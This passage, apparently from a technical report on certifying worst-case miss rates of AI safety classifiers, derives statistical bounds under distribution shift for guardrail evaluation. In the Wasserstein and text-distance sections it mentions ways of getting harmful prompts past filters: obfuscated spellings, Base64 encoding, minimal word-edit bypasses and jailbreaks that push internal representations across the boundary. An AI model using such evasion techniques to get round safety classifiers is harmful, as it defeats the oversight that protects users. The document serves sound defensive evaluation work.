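$$U = \max\Big\{u : \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}u^i(1-u)^{n-i} \ge \delta\Big\}.$$

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and a spreadsheet gives *U* as BETA.INV(0.95, *k*+1, *n*−*k*).

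*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a paper on using language models as judges, includes a short proof that the limit, *U*, falls below the true failure rate in at most 5% of tests. This happens only when a test produces so few failures that the chance of getting that many or fewer, given the true rate, is less than 5%.

If there are no misses, the sum has a single term, (1 − *u*)ⁿ, and

$$U = 1-\delta^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} \quad\text{for } \delta = 0.05.$$

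Doctors know the approximation as the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the warning that seeing no events does not justify concluding there is no risk. For 0 misses in 3,000 prompts, *U* is 0.0998%. A test with no errors needs at least 2,995 cases to bring the limit below 0.1%, as Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026) calculate for false alarms in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*.

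A worst-case estimate needs only an upper limit, so a one-sided interval is enough. Some authors use a two-sided interval, which reserves half of the error probability for a lower limit. For example, *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses one to bound the probability that a language model answers one fixed prompt harmfully. At 95% confidence, a two-sided interval would raise the upper limit for 0 misses in 3,000 from 0.10% to 0.12%.

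### The two-step certificate

The evaluator first computes *U* and then puts it into the worst-case formula in place of *p*. This works because every formula in the previous section rises with *p* until it reaches its cap of 1. Whenever *p* ≤ *U*, the worst case at *p* is therefore no higher than the worst case at *U*, and

$$\Pr\big(R(p) \le R(U)\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

For 0 misses in 3,000 and a chi-square radius of 0.1,

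$$R(U) = 0.000998 + \sqrt{0.1 \times 0.000998 \times 0.999002} \approx 0.011,$$

or 1.1%. The same test gives 0.5% under a density-ratio limit of 5 and 3.7% for a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.1 nats.

The second step uses no data, so it doesn't add to the 5% error probability. That 5% covers only unlucky test samples, not the chance that the deployment distribution lies outside the ball.

Adding test prompts lowers the worst-case estimate most when the sample is small. With an observed miss rate of 1% and a chi-square radius of 0.1, the worst case is 4.1% if *p* is exactly 1%. It is 4.6% for 100 misses in 10,000 prompts, 5.8% for 10 in 1,000 and 11.3% for 1 in 100. Testing more than 10,000 prompts can lower the estimate by only about another half a percentage point, because the shift could still raise a known 1% miss rate to 4.1%.

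Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a certificate of this type for vehicles in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*. They simulate a manoeuvre many times, count the runs that fail or come within a safety margin of failing, and apply the exact binomial limit to that count. The margin accounts for the shift. They tested the method in simulation at a 90% confidence level, with 100 trials per setting, and the manoeuvre they selected stayed within the tolerated failure rate in 94% to 100% of trials. Because they constructed the shift to fit inside the assumed radius, these trials tested the statistics but not the choice of radius.

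The target false-alarm rate α used to set a threshold in conformal prediction cannot replace *U*. Mandap and colleagues prove that if a conformal detector has a false-alarm rate of at most α, a shift of total variation distance ρ can raise it to at most α + ρ. But α limits only the average rate over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. A threshold calibrated on an unlucky set can have a rate well above α even before any shift. To certify the threshold in use, the evaluator needs fresh test data and a confidence limit for that threshold's error rate.

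### What happens if the observed zero goes into the formula

If an evaluator skips the first step and sets *p* = 0 after a test with no failures, the chi-square, Kullback-Leibler and density-ratio formulas all give zero at any radius, because there are no failures in the sample to reweight.

That would be fine if *p* were zero, but a test with no failures is weak evidence that it is. A classifier that misses 1 in 2,000 harmful prompts has a 22% chance of catching all 3,000 in a test. Its worst-case risk at a chi-square radius of 0.1 is 0.76%, but the evaluator would report 0% at every radius. The two-step certificate gives 1.1% at a radius of 0.1, which is above the true worst-case risk.

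The shortcut is also unstable. One miss in 3,000 moves its answer from 0% to 0.6%. The certificate moves from 1.1% to 1.4%.

When the sample contains no failures, total variation and Hellinger balls around it can give a worst case above zero only if their definition allows inputs outside the sample. Kuhn and colleagues note that the literature often uses a restricted version of divergence balls, which excludes such inputs whatever the divergence. With that version, the worst case for total variation is also zero. An evaluator using someone else's software should check which version it implements.

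Resampling doesn't help either, because the bootstrap draws new samples from the observed one, and a sample with no misses produces only samples with no misses. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that both the bootstrap interval and the ordinary Student interval shrink to [0, 0] when every observation is zero.

### Why the ball belongs around the source and not the sample

For most divergences, a single ball around the test sample cannot usefully cover both the sampling error and the shift. The sample puts all of its probability on *n* points, and a continuous distribution puts zero probability on any finite set of points. The total variation and Hellinger distances between them are therefore 1, the maximum, and the chi-square and Kullback-Leibler divergences are infinite, so a ball of any useful size around the sample contains no continuous distribution. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn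 (2015) note in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* that a Kullback-Leibler ball around the sample contains a continuous true distribution with probability 0.

Prompts are discrete, but there are so many possible ones that this makes little practical difference. If 3,000 distinct test prompts came from a source with 3 billion equally likely prompts, the Hellinger distance between sample and source would be 0.9995, and a ball with that radius gives a bound of 100% on the failure rate.

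In the two-step certificate, the ball is centred on *P*, the source of the test prompts. The sample only has to provide an upper limit for one number. Weber and colleagues take this route in their Corollary 3.1, which extends their Hellinger bound to finite samples. That bound uses the mean and standard deviation of the loss, so they need an upper limit for each. With sample mean *L̂*, sample standard deviation *S* and maximum loss *M*, they use two concentration inequalities, which limit how far a sample average or spread is likely to be from the true value:

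$$\mu \le \hat L + M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}, \qquad \sigma \le S + M\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n-1}}.$$

The limit for the mean is Hoeffding's inequality, and the one for the standard deviation is due to Maurer and Pontil. Each may fail with probability δ/2, so both hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Putting them into the Hellinger bound is valid because the bound rises with both quantities. (The paper's restriction on the radius turns out to be exactly the condition for this.)

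The formula printed in the corollary appears to be missing a term. As ρ approaches 0, it reduces to the observed mean, when it should still allow for sampling error. For 0 misses in 3,000, a radius of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives 3.3%. It is safer to substitute the two limits directly, as the paper's appendix describes, which gives 5.8%.

For a pass-or-fail loss, the Clopper-Pearson limit is much tighter than Hoeffding's. For the clean test of 3,000 prompts, it gives *U* = 0.1%, and the exact Hellinger formula then gives 3.0% instead of 5.8%. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any bounded loss, so it doesn't use the low variance of rare failures, and its limit for the mean is 2.5%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 1.8 million prompts with no failures. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that other inequalities could improve on Hoeffding's when the variance is low.

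The corollary is useful for severity scores, where Clopper-Pearson doesn't apply. In the earlier example, the average severity per harmful prompt was 0.0028 and the worst case at a Hellinger radius of 0.1 was 0.033. If those averages came from 10,000 prompts, allowing for sampling error raises the worst case to 0.054.

A ball around the sample does make sense for one divergence. Kuhn and colleagues describe the likelihood ambiguity set, which swaps the two distributions in the Kullback-Leibler divergence and so allows inputs that the sample doesn't contain. If the sample has no misses, a ball of radius *r* permits a miss rate of up to 1 − e⁻ʳ. Setting *r* = ln(1/δ)/*n* reproduces the Clopper-Pearson limit exactly. This radius covers only the sampling error, so the evaluator still needs another radius for the shift.

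### Near-duplicate prompts and wrong labels

The Clopper-Pearson limit assumes that the test prompts are independent draws. Developers often break this assumption when they produce a large test set by writing some templates and having a language model rephrase each one. Mandap and colleagues warn that the binomial model behind the limit can be invalid when prompts share an author or derive from the same earlier prompt.

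Take 3,000 prompts made from 300 templates, with ten versions of each. If the classifier always treats the ten versions alike, the test contains only 300 independent results. The limit for a clean test is then 1.0% instead of 0.1%, and the chi-square worst case is 4.1% instead of 1.1%. If the versions agree only partly, survey statisticians use

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r},$$

where *m* is the number of versions per template and *r* is the correlation between their outcomes. With *r* = 0.2, the 3,000 prompts are worth about 1,070, and the worst case is roughly 2%. The trouble is that nobody can estimate *r* from a test with no misses, because all the outcomes are the same. The cautious choice is to draw one version at random from each template and count templates. Duplication of this sort makes the limit overconfident without biasing the observed rate, whereas overlap between test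 and training data (benchmark contamination) usually makes the rate itself too low.

Wrong labels are a worse problem than a small sample because a larger test doesn't fix them. If annotators label an acceptable prompt as harmful and the classifier correctly passes it, the test counts that as a miss and overestimates the miss rate, which is the safer error. Labelling a harmful prompt as acceptable is more dangerous because it removes the prompt from the miss-rate calculation. Annotators are most likely to make this mistake on disguised requests, which the classifier is also most likely to miss.

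Suppose there were 3,030 harmful prompts, and the annotators and the classifier were both fooled by the same 30. The evaluator sees 3,000 harmful prompts and no misses, but the classifier really missed 1% of them. An evaluator who is willing to assume that labelling removed at most a share λ of the harmful prompts can allow for this by treating all of the removed prompts as misses:

$$p \le (1-\lambda)U + \lambda.$$

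If λ = 1%, the limit for *p* rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, and the chi-square worst case rises from 1.1% to 4.4%. A small labelling error therefore matters far more than the sampling error of a 3,000-prompt test. Estimating λ requires carefully rechecking prompts labelled acceptable, including ones that the classifier passed.

The same problem arises when a model supplies the labels. Nazeri and colleagues assume a "safety oracle" that labels outputs as harmful or safe, which can be a word list, a neural network or a human moderator. Their bounds apply to harm as the oracle labels it. If the oracle and the classifier under test were trained on similar data, they may well miss the same harmful outputs.

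### How many prompts does a claim need?

To plan a test, the evaluator solves the worst-case formula for the highest acceptable *p*, then finds how large *n* must be for a test with no misses to put *U* below that value. The following table gives the number of independent, correctly labelled harmful prompts needed at 95% confidence if the classifier misses none of them.

| Claimed worst-case miss rate | Density ratio, *k* = 5 | Chi-square, ρ = 0.1 | Kullback-Leibler, ρ = 0.1 nats |
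|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 299 | 221 | 1,114 |
| 2% | 748 | 1,023 | about 60,000 |
| 1% | 1,497 | 3,566 | about 18 million |

Halving the claimed failure rate doubles the required sample for the density ratio and, when the rate is small, roughly quadruples it for chi-square. For Kullback-Leibler, the required sample grows exponentially as the claimed rate falls, which makes a 1% claim infeasible at this radius. No sample is large enough to support a 1% claim with a total variation radius of 0.05 or a Hellinger radius of 0.1, because the worst-case estimates can't fall below the floors noted earlier, which are 5% and 2% respectively.

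To claim a worst-case failure rate of at most 1% at a chi-square radius of 0.1, the evaluator needs 3,566 prompts if the classifier misses none of them, about 5,650 if it misses one, and about 12,500 if it misses five. Planning for no misses is optimistic, because a classifier that misses 1 prompt in 5,000 is good enough for the claim but has only a 49% chance of getting through 3,566 prompts without a miss.

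An evaluator who finds a miss will be tempted to keep testing until the results look better. Mandap and colleagues note that the Clopper-Pearson limit requires a sample size fixed in advance, and that stopping in response to the results requires a sequential method instead. Repeating the whole test until one finds no misses causes a similar problem. If a classifier's true miss rate is 0.1%, a single test of 3,000 prompts has about a 5% chance of finding no misses. With five such tests, the chance that at least one finds no misses is about 23%.

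Testing many versions of a classifier on the same prompts also requires a correction. Cherenson and colleagues, who choose among many candidate manoeuvres, lower the error probability for each so that the total stays at δ. A developer who tries twenty thresholds on the same 3,000 prompts can divide δ = 0.05 by twenty and use 0.0025 for each. If the chosen threshold produced no misses, the upper limit on its miss rate rises from 0.10% to 0.20%, and the chi-square worst case rises from 1.1% to 1.6%.

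## What if inputs move away from the tested ones?

Users trying to get past a filter may start writing "expl0sives" with a zero. Sets of distributions that only reweight the tested prompts exclude any spelling that had no chance of appearing in the test. Total variation and Hellinger balls include such spellings, but they treat all new prompts alike, so swapping one letter counts as much as translating the prompt into another language.

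A bound based on total variation distance can be uninformative when every prompt changes slightly. If the test prompts all end without a full stop and the deployed ones all end with one, the two distributions have no prompt in common, so their total variation distance is 1. The bound on the miss rate is then 100%, although a full stop would hardly affect most classifiers. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, reject divergence balls for this reason when they audit classifiers for fairness. Blanchet and Murthy (2019), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, met the same problem in insurance and queueing, where two models can generate almost the same samples even though the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them is infinite. Both papers instead measure how far inputs have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

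### The cost of moving probability

Kuhn and colleagues describe the Wasserstein distance as the lowest cost of turning one pile of dirt into another, where moving a unit of dirt costs as much as the distance it travels. For inputs, a transport plan π pairs each *X* drawn from *P* with an *X*′ drawn from *Q*, and

$$W(P,Q) = \inf_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi \|X - X'\|.$$

The formula subtracts inputs from each other, so each text must first become an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. Distances between embeddings may not mean anything, a serious problem discussed at the end of this section. If adding a full stop moves every embedding by 0.02, the shift in the example has a Wasserstein distance of at most 0.02. A shift that moves 1% of the embeddings by 2 and leaves the rest unchanged also has a distance of at most 0.02.

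A Wasserstein ball of radius ρ contains every *Q* with *W*(*P*, *Q*) ≤ ρ. For a miss rate, the radius should measure only how far harmful inputs move. Ehyaei and colleagues show that if labels cannot change, a ball over all traffic limits the sum of the average distances moved by harmful and harmless inputs, each weighted by its share of traffic. So if one input in a hundred is harmful, a radius of 0.01 over all traffic lets the harmful inputs move by an average of 1.0.

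### Spending the budget on the nearest prompts

Let *d*(*x*) be the distance from a prompt *x* to the nearest point that the classifier would pass. For a prompt that it already misses, *d*(*x*) = 0. Suppose an adversary who wants as many misses as possible may move *n* equally weighted test prompts by an average distance of ρ, for a total budget of *n*ρ.

Moving a missed prompt, or moving a caught prompt only part of the way to the boundary, uses budget without raising the miss rate. Moving caught prompt *i* all the way uses *d*ᵢ of the budget and adds 1/*n* to the miss rate. Every caught prompt adds the same amount, so the adversary moves them in order of increasing *d*ᵢ until the budget runs out.

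In a hypothetical test, the classifier missed 2 of 100 harmful prompts. The five caught prompts nearest the boundary were at distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 from it.

| Prompts moved | Distance of the last one | Total cost | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 6% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 7% |

A radius of 0.01 gives a budget of 100 × 0.01 = 1.0, which pays for four prompts, so the worst case is 6%. A radius of 0.008 pays for three and half of the fourth, which gives 5.5%. (The adversary is moving probability, so half a prompt is allowed.)

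Chen and Xie prove in *Distributionally Robust Universal Classification* that this sorting procedure gives the exact worst case for any fixed classifier and a ball around the sample. Their version also allows labels to change, which uses up κ of the radius per unit of probability, so it replaces *d*ᵢ with κ wherever κ is smaller. If κ is finite, the worst case reaches 100% once the radius equals κ. For a miss rate, the labels stay fixed, so κ is infinite.

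Unlike the reweighting formulas, the procedure gives a sensible answer when a test has no failures. If the classifier had caught the two missed prompts by a wide margin, the worst case at radius 0.01 would be 4%, whereas chi-square would give 0%. However, the procedure requires a distance for every prompt near the boundary, so a table of verdicts is not enough.

The calculation can also start from a tolerable error rate and give the allowable radius. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) shows that the worst-case error stays at or below a level α as long as the radius is at most α times the average distance of the nearest α share of inputs. In the example, the nearest 5% of prompts have distances 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which average 0.12. An evaluator who can tolerate a miss rate of 5% can therefore allow a radius of up to 0.05 × 0.12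 = 0.006.

Someone without exact distances may still know roughly how crowded the boundary is. Ehyaei and colleagues assume that the share of inputs within a small distance *t* of the boundary is at most proportional to *t*. If the caught prompts within *t* make up at most a share *ct*, moving a share *m* of them costs at least *m*²/2*c*, and

$$R \le p + \sqrt{2c\rho}.$$

The example has one prompt per 0.1 of distance, so *c* = 0.1 and the bound at ρ = 0.01 is 6.5%, close to the exact 6%. The increase scales with the square root of the radius, so cutting the radius by a factor of a hundred cuts the increase only by a factor of ten.

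### Why a jump from 0 to 1 is not fatal

Many Wasserstein results require a Lipschitz loss, meaning that moving an input by a distance *s* changes the loss by at most *Ls* for some constant *L*. Kuhn and colleagues show that the average of such a loss can rise by at most *L*ρ within the ball of radius ρ. A pass-or-fail loss jumps at the boundary between pass and fail, so it has no finite *L*. Ehyaei and colleagues note that off-the-shelf bounds fail for fairness measures for the same reason.

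A ramp gets around this. Replace the 0–1 loss with one that is 1 for every miss and falls steadily to 0 at a distance *r* from the failure region. The ramp is never below the 0–1 loss, and its Lipschitz constant is 1/*r*, so for every *r* > 0

$$R \le \mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(0,\, 1 - d(X)/r)\big] + \frac{\rho}{r}.$$

In the example with ρ = 0.01, *r* = 0.25 gives 2.8% + 4% = 6.8%, and *r* = 0.5 gives 4% + 2% = 6%, which is the exact worst case. Blanchet and Murthy prove that the lowest value over all *r* always equals the worst case. Their theorem covers any loss that never jumps upward as an input leaves a boundary point. A miss as defined earlier (a score at or below the threshold) meets this condition if the score is continuous. An evaluator can therefore search over the single number *r* instead of over all distributions, and even a poor choice of *r* gives a valid bound.

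*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) studies the same quantity under the name of the worst-case probability of the error domain.

### Limiting how far any single prompt can move

The ball described so far, known as type-1, limits the average movement. A type-∞ ball limits the movement of every input to δ. The adversary then has no budget to allocate and simply moves every prompt that is close enough:

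$$R = P\big(d(X) \le \delta\big).$$

With δ = 0.3, the example gives the two missed prompts plus the three at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, or 5%.

A radius of 0.3 has a very different effect in a type-1 ball. Suppose the other 93 prompts all lie at distance 1. The budget is then 30. The five nearest prompts use 1.5 of it, and the remaining 28.5 covers another 28.5 prompts, which gives a worst case of 35.5%. There are also types in between, such as type 2, which squares the distances and the radius. A radius of 0.01 in a type-2 ball gives a budget of 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, which covers only the prompt at 0.1, so the worst case is 3%.

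The type-∞ limit suits small changes that affect everybody, such as a new keyboard that capitalises words differently. It describes jailbreaks poorly, because if one user completely rewrites one prompt, the deployment distribution falls outside the ball. A type-1 ball of radius 0.01 allows such a rewrite, since 1% of the prompts may move by a distance of 1.

### Exact distances for linear scores

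For a linear score *w*·*x* + *b* and threshold τ, the distance from a caught input to the boundary is

$$d(x) = \frac{w\cdot x + b - \tau}{\|w\|_*}.$$

The numerator is the margin by which the input clears the threshold. The denominator is the dual norm of the weights, which is the most the weighted sum can change when *x* moves by a distance of 1. This norm depends on how the evaluator measures distance. With weights (3, 4) and a margin of 1, the boundary is 1/5 away in Euclidean distance, 1/7 away if distance means the largest absolute change in any coordinate, and 1/4 away if it means the sum of the absolute changes.

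Most guardrails end in a layer of this kind, followed by a sigmoid. The sigmoid preserves order, so a threshold of 0.5 on the score is the same as a threshold of 0 on the weighted sum, and the formula is exact for the numbers that enter the final layer. If the dual norm of the weights is 10, the five nearest caught prompts in the example have weighted sums of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and scores of 0.73, 0.88, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.993. The prompt that scores 0.98 is among the four that turn into misses at a radius of 0.01, even though its score looks safe. Evaluators should use unrounded scores, because weighted sums of 6 and 20 both give scores that round to 1.00.

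Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, had already found a way to compute such bounds for logistic classifiers, which apply a sigmoid to a weighted sum. They solve one linear program for the highest misclassification probability in the ball and another for the lowest. Sorting the distances also gives the highest probability, without a solver.

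### When the scores alone are enough

With a linear score, the evaluator can compute every distance from the scores and the dual norm, without the embeddings. The worst case over a ball of high-dimensional inputs equals the worst case over a ball of one-dimensional scores, with the radius multiplied by the score's Lipschitz constant *L*. Huang, Li and Mao (2025) call this projection equivalence in *When Wasserstein DRO Reduces Exactly*.

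For every other Lipschitz score, the one-dimensional calculation still gives an upper bound, because moving an input by *s* moves its score by at most *Ls*. Huang and colleagues prove that the bound is exact if and only if, from every input and for every step length *s*, some step of that length changes the score by the full *Ls*.

In binary classification, the score must be able to rise and fall at the full rate, because a harmful input is misclassified when its score is too low and an acceptable one when its score is too high. With Euclidean distance, only linear scores can do this. If distance is the sum of the absolute coordinate changes, some nonlinear scores can too, such as one coordinate plus any function of the other coordinates whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

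For the miss rate alone, only falls in the score matter, and the condition is easier to meet. A system that flags a prompt only when all of several linear detectors fire meets it if the detectors' weights have equal dual norms. The distance to failure is then the distance to the nearest detector's boundary. Flagging a prompt when any detector fires is a more natural design for safety, but such systems generally don't meet the condition, because the adversary has to get past all the detectors at once. For these systems, the one-dimensional figure may be too high.

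### The simplest recipe

The bound that Cherenson and colleagues use in their safety filter for vehicles needs no exact distances. It assumes a type-∞ ball of radius δ and a score with Lipschitz constant *L*. If a moved prompt scores at or below τ, the original prompt was at most δ away and scored at most τ + *L*δ. Every prompt that could become a miss is therefore in the inflated failure set of prompts that score τ + *L*δ or less, and

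$$R \le P\big(f(X) \le \tau + L\delta\big).$$

An evaluator fixes δ, raises the threshold by *L*δ, and counts how many harmful test prompts fall at or below the raised threshold. The Clopper-Pearson limit for that count accounts for sampling error. In the example, *L* = 10 for the weighted sum and δ = 0.3, so the threshold rises from 0 to 3. Five of the 100 prompts fall at or below it, which gives a 95% upper limit of 10.2%.

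The bound depends on whether the evaluator uses scores from before or after the sigmoid. After the sigmoid, whose slope is at most ¼, the Lipschitz constant is 2.5 and the threshold rises from 0.5 to 1.25. No score exceeds 1, so every prompt counts as a possible miss and the bound is 100%. The bound is this loose because the constant has to cover the steepest part of the sigmoid but is also applied to the flat part. Before the sigmoid, the bound is exact for a linear score.

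Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, have a counterpart for type-1 balls. They predict regions that a moving system should stay inside, and bound the probability that it leaves them. At most a share ρ/*r* of the probability can move further than *r*, because otherwise the average would exceed ρ. Everything else moves by *r* or less, so

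$$R \le P\big(d(X) \le r\big) + \frac{\rho}{r}.$$

With *r* = 0.25 and ρ = 0.01, four of the 100 prompts lie within *r*, and the bound is 4% + 4% = 8%. The ramp gives 6.8% for the same *r*, but this version uses only a count, so the binomial limit applies. That limit raises the first term to 8.9% and the total to 12.9%. The evaluator should choose *r* before looking at the results.

In Pantazis and Chong's simulations, the measured rate under a mild shift always stayed below the bound. They caution that ρ/*r* can become very large for bigger shifts. It is already 40% at ρ = 0.1 and *r* = 0.25.

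### Lipschitz constants of deep networks

The exact formula for linear scores measures movement just before the final layer. Measuring it at the input requires a Lipschitz constant for the whole network, and computing that constant exactly is NP-hard even for networks with two layers. Evaluators usually multiply the constants of the individual layers instead. If each of 30 layers can at most double a distance, the product is about a billion. The true constant may be far smaller, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. The standard attention layers in language models also have no finite constant unless the inputs are bounded.

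Overestimating *L* has the same effect as enlarging the radius. If *L* is ten times too large, every estimated distance is ten times too small. In the example with 93 prompts at distance 1, the worst case at ρ = 0.01 then rises from 6% to 15.5%. If *L* is a billion times too large, the worst case is 100%. This is why, in the comparison by Weber and colleagues, some Wasserstein certificates loosened as networks grew.

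Cherenson and colleagues allow the constant to be estimated from data when they cannot derive it. For a simulated racing car, they set *L* = 2.0 from 100 recorded laps. Under realistic noise, the car completed a half lap safely in 92% of 50 trials with their filter and in 76% without it. The filter helped, but this is little evidence that 2.0 is a valid constant. The steepest slope between pairs of sampled points can never exceed the true constant and is usually smaller, and a constant that is too small makes the bound too low.

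Their proof requires the score to be Lipschitz only within δ of the failure region, so an evaluator can ignore steep changes in the score among prompts that the classifier catches easily. For a guardrail, the evaluator still has to find a Lipschitz constant for the region near the boundary. Measuring movement at the final layer avoids this problem, but the interpretation of the estimate then depends on what a distance between internal representations means.

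### What is a small change to a text?

A radius is useful only if the shifts people worry about are small in the chosen distance. A small change in an image's pixel values usually leaves the picture looking the same, but the distance between two text embeddings may not match the difference in meaning. A harmful request encoded in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits, keeps its meaning but may land far from the original. "Which cleaning products are safe to mix?" and "Which cleaning products are unsafe to mix?" differ by two letters and may land close together.

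One kind of mismatch makes the worst case too high but still valid. If the passing point nearest to a harmful prompt belongs to a harmless prompt, the formula counts a correct decision as a miss. Points that correspond to no text have the same effect. With the other kind, a harmful rewrite lands far from the original, outside a radius chosen to cover "small changes in wording", and the real miss rate can exceed the worst case. Jailbreaks are likely to fall into this second group, especially when the evaluator uses the classifier's own representation, because a jailbreak succeeds by moving that representation across the boundary.

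The units of distance are also arbitrary. Doubling every number that enters the final layer and halving that layer's weights leaves all the verdicts unchanged but doubles every distance. A radius of 0.01 for one guardrail therefore can't be compared with a radius of 0.01 for another. Dividing all distances by the average distance between two paraphrases of the same prompt would fix the scale, but not the ordering of these distances.

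Chen and Xie's paper includes a variant that avoids points that correspond to no text by allowing inputs to move only to other inputs in the sample. A caught prompt can then become a failure only by moving to a prompt that the classifier actually missed. Chen and Xie use this variant for training and prove that, for the best classifier, its worst case approaches the unrestricted one as the sample grows. For a single test set, the restriction can lower the worst-case estimate but not raise it. If labels are fixed and the sample contains no misses, the worst case is again zero because there are no missed prompts to move to.

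A better reply is to stop using embeddings. Blanchet and Murthy don't require the cost of a move to come from a norm or to be symmetric. The cost must be non-negative, zero only when the input doesn't change, and free of certain jumps. Every cost on a discrete set of texts meets the last condition. An evaluator could therefore use the number of words edited, or the minutes a person needs to make the change, and the budget calculation would still work.

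The hard part is finding *d*(*x*), the smallest number of edits that gets a harmful prompt past the classifier while keeping it harmful. Suppose an automated attack on the 98 caught prompts finds bypasses with 1, 2, 3 and 4 edited words, and a person confirms that the edited prompts are still harmful. At an average of 0.1 edits per prompt, the budget is 10 and the calculation gives 6%. But the attack may have missed shorter bypasses, so the distances may be too large and the 6% too low. Valid Lipschitz constants instead underestimate the distances, which makes the worst case too high. Only exhaustive search gives exact distances for edits, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 20-word prompt has about a million one-word substitutions and more than 400 billion two-word ones.

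## What follows from the mean and spread of a classifier's internal scores?

Finding how far each harmful prompt lies from the boundary requires either access to the model or a long search. The mean and standard deviation of the scores are much easier to get and also give a bound on the miss rate. The ambiguity set is then a moment set, which has no radius and contains every distribution with a given mean and covariance, even one that otherwise barely resembles the tested distribution.

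### From thousands of numbers to one

A guardrail's last hidden state *x* is the list of numbers, often thousands, that enters its final layer. This layer computes a weighted sum called the logit, *z* = *w*·*x* + *b*. The score is at or below the threshold τ exactly when the logit is at or below *t* = ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is 0 when τ = 0.5.

If the hidden states of harmful prompts have mean μ and covariance Σ, their logits have mean *m* = *w*·μ + *b* and variance *s*² = *w*ᵀΣ*w*. Conversely, every distribution of logits with mean *m* and variance *s*² comes from some distribution of hidden states with mean μ and covariance Σ. Popescu proved this in 2007, and Kuhn and colleagues also prove it. The proof takes a random hidden state with this mean and covariance, removes the part that determines the logit, and replaces it with one that gives a logit drawn from the desired distribution.

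Searching over distributions of one number therefore gives exactly the same worst case as searching over distributions of thousands of numbers. The evaluator can compute *m* and *s* from the logits of the harmful test prompts, without the covariance matrix.

### Cantelli's bound

Let κ = (*m* − *t*)/*s*, the number of standard deviations by which the mean logit for harmful prompts exceeds the threshold. Let *Y* = (*m* − *z*)/*s*, the number of standard deviations by which a harmful prompt's logit falls below that mean. *Y* has mean 0 and variance 1, and the classifier misses the prompt when *Y* ≥ κ.

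For any *c* ≥ 0, the parabola (*Y* + *c*)²/(κ + *c*)² is at least 1 for every miss and never negative. Its average is thus at least the miss rate, which gives

$$\Pr(Y \ge \kappa) \le \frac{1+c^2}{(\kappa+c)^2}.$$

The right side is smallest at *c* = 1/κ, where it becomes

$$R = \frac{1}{1+\kappa^2}.$$

This is Cantelli's inequality, also called the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. It holds for κ > 0. If the average score of harmful prompts is at or below the threshold, the worst-case failure rate is 100%.

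One distribution attains the bound. It places a share 1/(1 + κ²) of the prompts exactly at the threshold, where they count as misses, and the rest at *s*/κ above the mean. If the test logits have mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 0, then κ = 3. In the worst case, 10% of the prompts have a logit of 0 and 90% have a logit of 3.33, which gives the same mean and standard deviation as in the test.

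Real scores are unlikely to take only two values, so an evaluator may want to assume more about their shape. If the distribution is symmetric, the bound is 1/(2κ²), half the two-sided Chebyshev bound. If it also has a single peak, Gauss's inequality lowers the bound to 2/(9κ²) for κ above about 1.15.

| κ | Any distribution | Symmetric | Symmetric, single peak | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 21% | 16% |
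| 2 | 20% | 12.5% | 5.6% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 10% | 5.6% | 2.5% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 0.00003% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% | practically 0 |

Assuming a normal distribution is risky because harmful prompts probably don't form one symmetric group. Suppose 95% of them are blunt, with a mean logit of 4, and 5% are disguised, with a mean logit of −1, and each group is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier then misses 4.2% of all harmful prompts. The combined mean is 3.75 and the combined standard deviation is 1.48, so κ = 2.54. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation would give a miss rate of only 0.56%, while Cantelli's bound is 13.5%.

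Lowering the worst case to 1% requires a margin κ of at least √99, or about 9.95, whereas 2.33 would be enough if the scores were normally distributed. With a mean internal score of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, the developer would have to lower the threshold from an output score of 0.5 to about 0.001, which would presumably flag most ordinary traffic.

Using more than one detector can lower the worst-case failure rate. Kuhn and colleagues describe Marshall and Olkin's generalisation of this bound, which covers any convex failure region and replaces κ with the distance from the mean to the region, measured in standard deviations. If a system flags a prompt when either of two linear detectors fires, it misses only the harmful prompts that get past both, and these form a convex region. With κ = 2 for each detector and uncorrelated logits, the squared distance is 4 + 4 = 8 and the worst case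 is 1/9, or 11%, compared with 20% for one detector. The worst case rises to 16% at a correlation of 0.5, and to 20% if the two detectors always agree.

Researchers have also used the bound to train classifiers. *A Unified Robust Classification Model* (2012) describes the minimax probability machine of Lanckriet and colleagues, which chooses the linear boundary with the highest worst-case accuracy given each class's mean and covariance. *Deep Minimax Probability Machine* (2019) trains a deep network by the same criterion.

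### Very confident scores can raise the bound

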